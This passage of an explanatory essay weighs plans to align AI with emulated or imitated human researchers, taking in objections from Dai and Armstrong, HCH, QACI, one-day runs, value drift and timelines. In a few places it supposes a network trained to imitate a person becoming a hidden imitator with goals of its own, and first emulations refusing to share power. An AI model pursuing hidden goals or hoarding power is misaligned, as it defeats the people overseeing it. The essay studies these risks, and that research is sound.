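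If the size and shape of synapses were enough to predict the proteins, researchers could use powerful X-ray machines instead. Dalrymple put the machines' cost at about $3 billion. To test whether size and shape are enough, researchers would still have to measure the proteins in samples from every part of the brain.

Suppose the project succeeds, and 100 researchers run at 100 times human speed for three years. Each of them lives for 300 subjective years, and together they do 30,000 years of work. But their computers wouldn't speed up with them, so if testing an idea meant training an AI system for a week, they would wait almost two subjective years for the result. The operators could pause them during experiments, but the team would gain much less from its speed. Fast researchers would therefore be better suited to mathematics and theory than to experiments.

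The discussion's organisers also suggested that the software might not reproduce how synapses change. The upload might then resemble Henry Molaison, known as H.M., who could form almost no new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. Such an upload would need notes to build on the previous week's work.

If the uploads do learn normally, Dalrymple's plan relies on healthy people staying interested in their work for far longer than a career. The best support for this assumption is the finding that boredom comes from having nothing left to learn or no reason to care, rather than from the passage of time. Alignment research should offer plenty to learn for at least a few decades.

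### Loyalty to the original

In 2025, the AI researcher Cole Wyeth argued that emulation may be almost the only way to align a mind more capable than a human. Wyeth thinks a person and a faster copy of them would probably care about each other, and about the same family, friends and problems. Other methods would have to build a detailed model of the person to serve them well, and if that model kept improving, it would eventually become an emulation.

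Wyeth proposes training a neural network to imitate a person instead of waiting for brain scanners. The training would use recordings of the person's brain activity to make their actions easier to predict. If the recordings were completely up to date, the network could just read off a decision the person had already made. The trainers would therefore supply older and older recordings, so that the network had to reproduce more of the thinking itself. They would also start with an untrained network instead of an existing large model, so that a failed imitation would probably not begin much smarter than the person.

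A well-known danger of training a network to imitate a person is that it might produce a clever imitator with goals of its own, because predicting everything someone will do may require being cleverer than they are. Wyeth accepts this argument but thinks that enough data about the brain could make it easier for the network to become a copy of the person than an imitator of this kind. Nobody has shown that this works. It would be especially hard to check over long periods, because nobody knows how a particular person would behave after 1,000 years.

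Wyeth concedes that a copy running 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane, though equally fast companions should reduce that danger. He also concedes a problem that is harder to deal with, which is that he expects the copy to drift away from the original unless someone deliberately works to prevent it. The copy would have to keep studying the original just to remember exactly what the original wanted, and Wyeth suspects that in most cases close alignment would eventually weaken to caring at least a little.

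The person who was copied would change too, though much more slowly. If the copy ran at 100 times human speed, then after one calendar year the original person would be a year older and the copy a century older. Whether they still cared about the same things would depend mainly on whether people's values have a lasting core, and existing panel studies are too short to show whether they do.

Another of Wyeth's ideas would give the emulation no time to drift. A person could run an emulation of themselves for 20 seconds at a time, to predict whether they were about to regret a step in their reasoning.

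### Whether reflection leads anywhere good

The computer scientist Wei Dai has criticised these plans for years. His *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* compares people with machine-learning systems, which often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Human values also developed under a narrow range of conditions. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or find wrong but extremely persuasive arguments.

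Dai also doubts that reflection would lead everyone, or even one person, to a single answer. There may be facts about how to turn confused feelings into consistent preferences, and an emulated human might not be good enough at philosophy to discover them. In that case, a system designed for philosophy could do better than any emulation. Wyeth replies that the plan needs only some of the emulations to work out what they want, and that they would have plenty of time once the immediate danger from AI passed. Wyeth doesn't believe in "correct" values, and agrees that where a person ends up may depend on their surroundings.

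Dai worries that people form many of their moral views by competing for status, and that some of these competitions reward refusing to reconsider. A group of emulations could spend 300 years trying to impress one another. *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, which presents a rival approach called MetaEthical.AI, makes a similar criticism. It argues that simulating a whole person copies their biases along with their reasoning, and that the emulations might be "driven subtly insane by the strange, unprecedented circumstances". MetaEthical.AI would extract only the standards that people use when they reason well. But its design assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of human brains, and nobody knows how to separate a person's reasoning from their biases.

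Dai's most practical objection concerns power. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page of collected remarks on the subject, quotes the suggestion that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power. The first emulations might not need to cooperate with anyone, so they might refuse to upload other people or do terrible things with the resources of galaxies.

Wyeth proposes choosing the first emulations carefully and governing their society well, but admits that humans have factory farms despite laws against animal cruelty. Dai answers that careful selection causes its own problems. For example, people chosen for their skill at philosophy would be much more likely to be atheists than the general population, and many people would object to being represented by them. Wyeth can't guarantee that the first group would share its power, and says only that Wyeth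 would personally try to upload many more people if included in the group.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objects that we can already name several ways idealized reflection could fail. Social pressure could go wrong, or the ideal environment could twist people in ways we can't predict. People might also choose what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks wonderful to whoever evaluates it but hides something terrible. He argues that because we know the process could fail, we can't define what people value as whatever it produces.

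A common reply is that the emulated people can think of these dangers too. They could isolate part of their society, let it reflect, and then inspect the results from outside. Armstrong objects that they might miss a particular danger, or notice it only after they had changed too much to care. Including many different people would make someone more likely to notice, but a larger group would also create more social pressure.

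Operators of a real emulation could have a fresh copy of the original scan examine the older mind every subjective decade. This would catch cruelty or madness fairly reliably but subtle changes less reliably, and the fresh copy would have all of the original's blind spots.

### Three hundred years in one-day pieces

Another way to deal with drift is to run each emulated human too briefly for it to happen. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines a procedure that gives the right answer to any question. A machine could then use it to decide what to do. His later design for such a procedure is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

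Suppose someone has a day to advise a city on whether to build a bridge. They ask other copies of themselves what the bridge would cost, whether the river floods and how traffic would change. Each copy also has a day and can pass smaller questions to more copies. Nobody works for more than a day, but the group can consider far more than one person could.

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) uses a similar unit. A real person gets a file containing a question and has a fixed period, such as a day, to write a reply. Leake mathematically defines the reply this person would have written if the file had contained a different question. That reply can include a new question, which goes to the same person at the start of the same day, so the process can continue for any number of days without the person getting older.

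Robin Hanson expects short-lived copies for economic reasons. In *The Age of Em*, many emulations copy themselves for a task lasting a few hours or a day, after which the copy ends or retires. Operators of a research project could similarly start a rested copy from the same scan each morning and give it the previous copy's notes.

The three arrangements below each provide about 300 years of thought. In the tree, each person consults ten copies, and the questions pass down through six levels. That takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 runs of one day each.

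| | One long life | One-day runs in sequence | One-day runs in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest mind, counting from the scan | 300 years | 1 day | 1 day |
| What passes from one day to the next | Memories, skills, habits and moods | Notes | Questions and answers |
| Longest chain of handovers | None | About 110,000 | 5 down and 5 back |
| Tasks that suit it | Work that needs deep familiarity | Long work with clear stages | Questions that divide into parts |

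One-day runs remove some of the psychological risks, because no copy has time to exhaust its interests, get used to its surroundings or forget its original friends. But research on time horizons suggests that each copy might prefer to spend its only day with the people it loves. Starting and ending 110,000 conscious copies would also be a serious moral problem if ending one were anything like killing someone.

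The loss of learning could be severe. A mathematician who needs six months to absorb a new theory could never use it in a one-day run, however good the notes were. Operators could scan someone who already knew the theory, but that wouldn't help with theories invented during the project. If every copy left 500 words of notes, the notes would total 55 million words and take about 3,700 hours to read. Later copies would have to rely on summaries, which would give whoever wrote them great influence over those copies.

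A fault in the scan would affect every run too. A comment in *Superintelligence 22*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists ways a copied brain could fail to match the person, such as scanning at the wrong level of detail. In one long life, the fault might become clear after a few years, but a series of one-day copies might repeat a small error in judgment 110,000 times without anyone noticing a change.

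### How change gets into the notes

Resetting the brain each morning does not completely reset the project's values. Suppose a day's experience shifts a value by a small amount, d, and the next copy picks up a share, k, of the previous copy's total shift by reading its notes:

today's shift = k × yesterday's shift + d

If k is less than 1, the total cannot exceed d ÷ (1 − k). The table uses a daily shift of 0.00002 standard deviations, or about 0.007 a year, which is close to the average rise in hedonism among the Dutch adults in the panel studies. The values of k are invented.

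| Share of the shift that the notes pass on | Total shift after 300 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 0.0002 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 |
| 100%, as in one continuous life with nothing pulling the person back | 2.2 |

Even if the notes pass on 99.9% of the shift, the total stays about a hundred times smaller than in the continuous life. This is because each copy starts with its original values, which undo a little of the shift every day.

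Arguments can break this pattern. If one copy writes an argument that convinces every fresh copy that reads it, its conclusion passes on in full, however often the operators reset the brain. The process may favour such arguments, because copies will tend to preserve and improve the notes they find most convincing. After 110,000 runs, the notes could contain a text that is extremely persuasive to this particular person, whether or not it is true. HCH has the same weakness, since a persuasive bad answer from a copy at the bottom of the tree could travel up to the top.

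The most important finding for these designs is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's: the order in which people consider moral cases changes their verdicts, even among philosophers. A copy that read the same notes in a different order might reach a different conclusion and write different notes for the next copy. Operators could test for this by giving several copies the notes in different orders, then pass on only the conclusions the copies shared. They could also ask some copies to answer the question without any notes.

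Successfully resetting an emulation would preserve the original person's mistakes as well as their virtues. If a merchant from 1750 who saw nothing wrong with the slave trade were emulated and reset every day, each new copy would start with that view. Even if someone wrote down a good argument against it, every copy would have to be persuaded again.

### A reflection for everyone

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needs to decide what kind of future to aim for. This period, which philosophers call the long reflection, could last for centuries, but it would involve whole societies instead of a few emulations. Ordinary people could take part by living their lives and arguing with one another.

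Recent writers are less confident that people would end up agreeing. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that most of humanity probably wouldn't converge on the right values even under fairly good conditions. They put more hope in bargains between groups that want different things. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, considers whether a good future requires people to agree on philosophy or only requires well-designed institutions.

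Dai would prefer to pause AI for at least several decades. People would use that time to try to increase human intelligence and understand what makes philosophical reasoning reliable, and only then build an AI to help with the remaining questions. Wyeth likes the idea but doubts that a very long pause is possible, because it would become harder to enforce as computers got cheaper.

A society has some protection that a single emulation lacks. Its members start with different values, so one person's obsession is unlikely to take over, and critics can form their own groups. But people who share a culture can change together without noticing. If they used AI advisers that all gave similar advice, a society of billions might explore little more than one person would.

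The outcome of a long reflection depends heavily on why old and young people have different values, which the two Dutch panel studies disagreed about. If the main reason is that they were born in different generations, three centuries of reflection would go very differently for people who had stopped aging than for ordinary mortals, with new generations replacing old ones. People who had stopped aging might need to keep raising children, and give them real power, to prevent their society's values from becoming stuck.

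### Whether emulations could arrive in time

Advanced AI is coming much faster than brain emulation. The Allen Institute expects human emulation to take a few decades, and Dalrymple's target of 2040 depended on unlimited funding, which nobody has provided. Unless something changes, AI systems will very probably be doing most alignment research before anyone can upload an alignment researcher.

AI could speed up work on emulation, and in the 2023 discussion Dalrymple ranked the tasks by how soon AI could take them over. Deep learning had been speeding up the tracing of neurons in images since 2017. Modelling how neurons behave would come next, followed by finding better ways to use microscopes and then designing them. Planning the manufacture of hundreds of thousands of microscopes and keeping them working would come last. He thought fully automating this last stage would take abilities close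 to those of a superintelligence that could maintain its own fleet of robots.

An AI capable enough could build the emulations quickly, but people would need to trust it before they had any emulations to help them check it. Fast emulations could help prepare for such an AI only if governments delayed the AI for long enough, or if weaker AI systems first removed most of the obstacles to building emulations. Wyeth's imitation method might arrive sooner because it doesn't need a complete scan, but Wyeth expects it to fall behind ordinary AI development unless people pause the more dangerous kinds of research.

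Christiano's two plans avoid this delay because neither requires a working emulation. The 2012 version needs an AI that can reason about an emulated person without anyone running the emulation, and the 2021 version uses people who are already alive. HCH doesn't strictly need emulations either, because researchers can train AI systems to imitate people's answers to short questions. These plans could be ready in time, but the AI would have to predict how people would think and change, often over periods for which no data exist.
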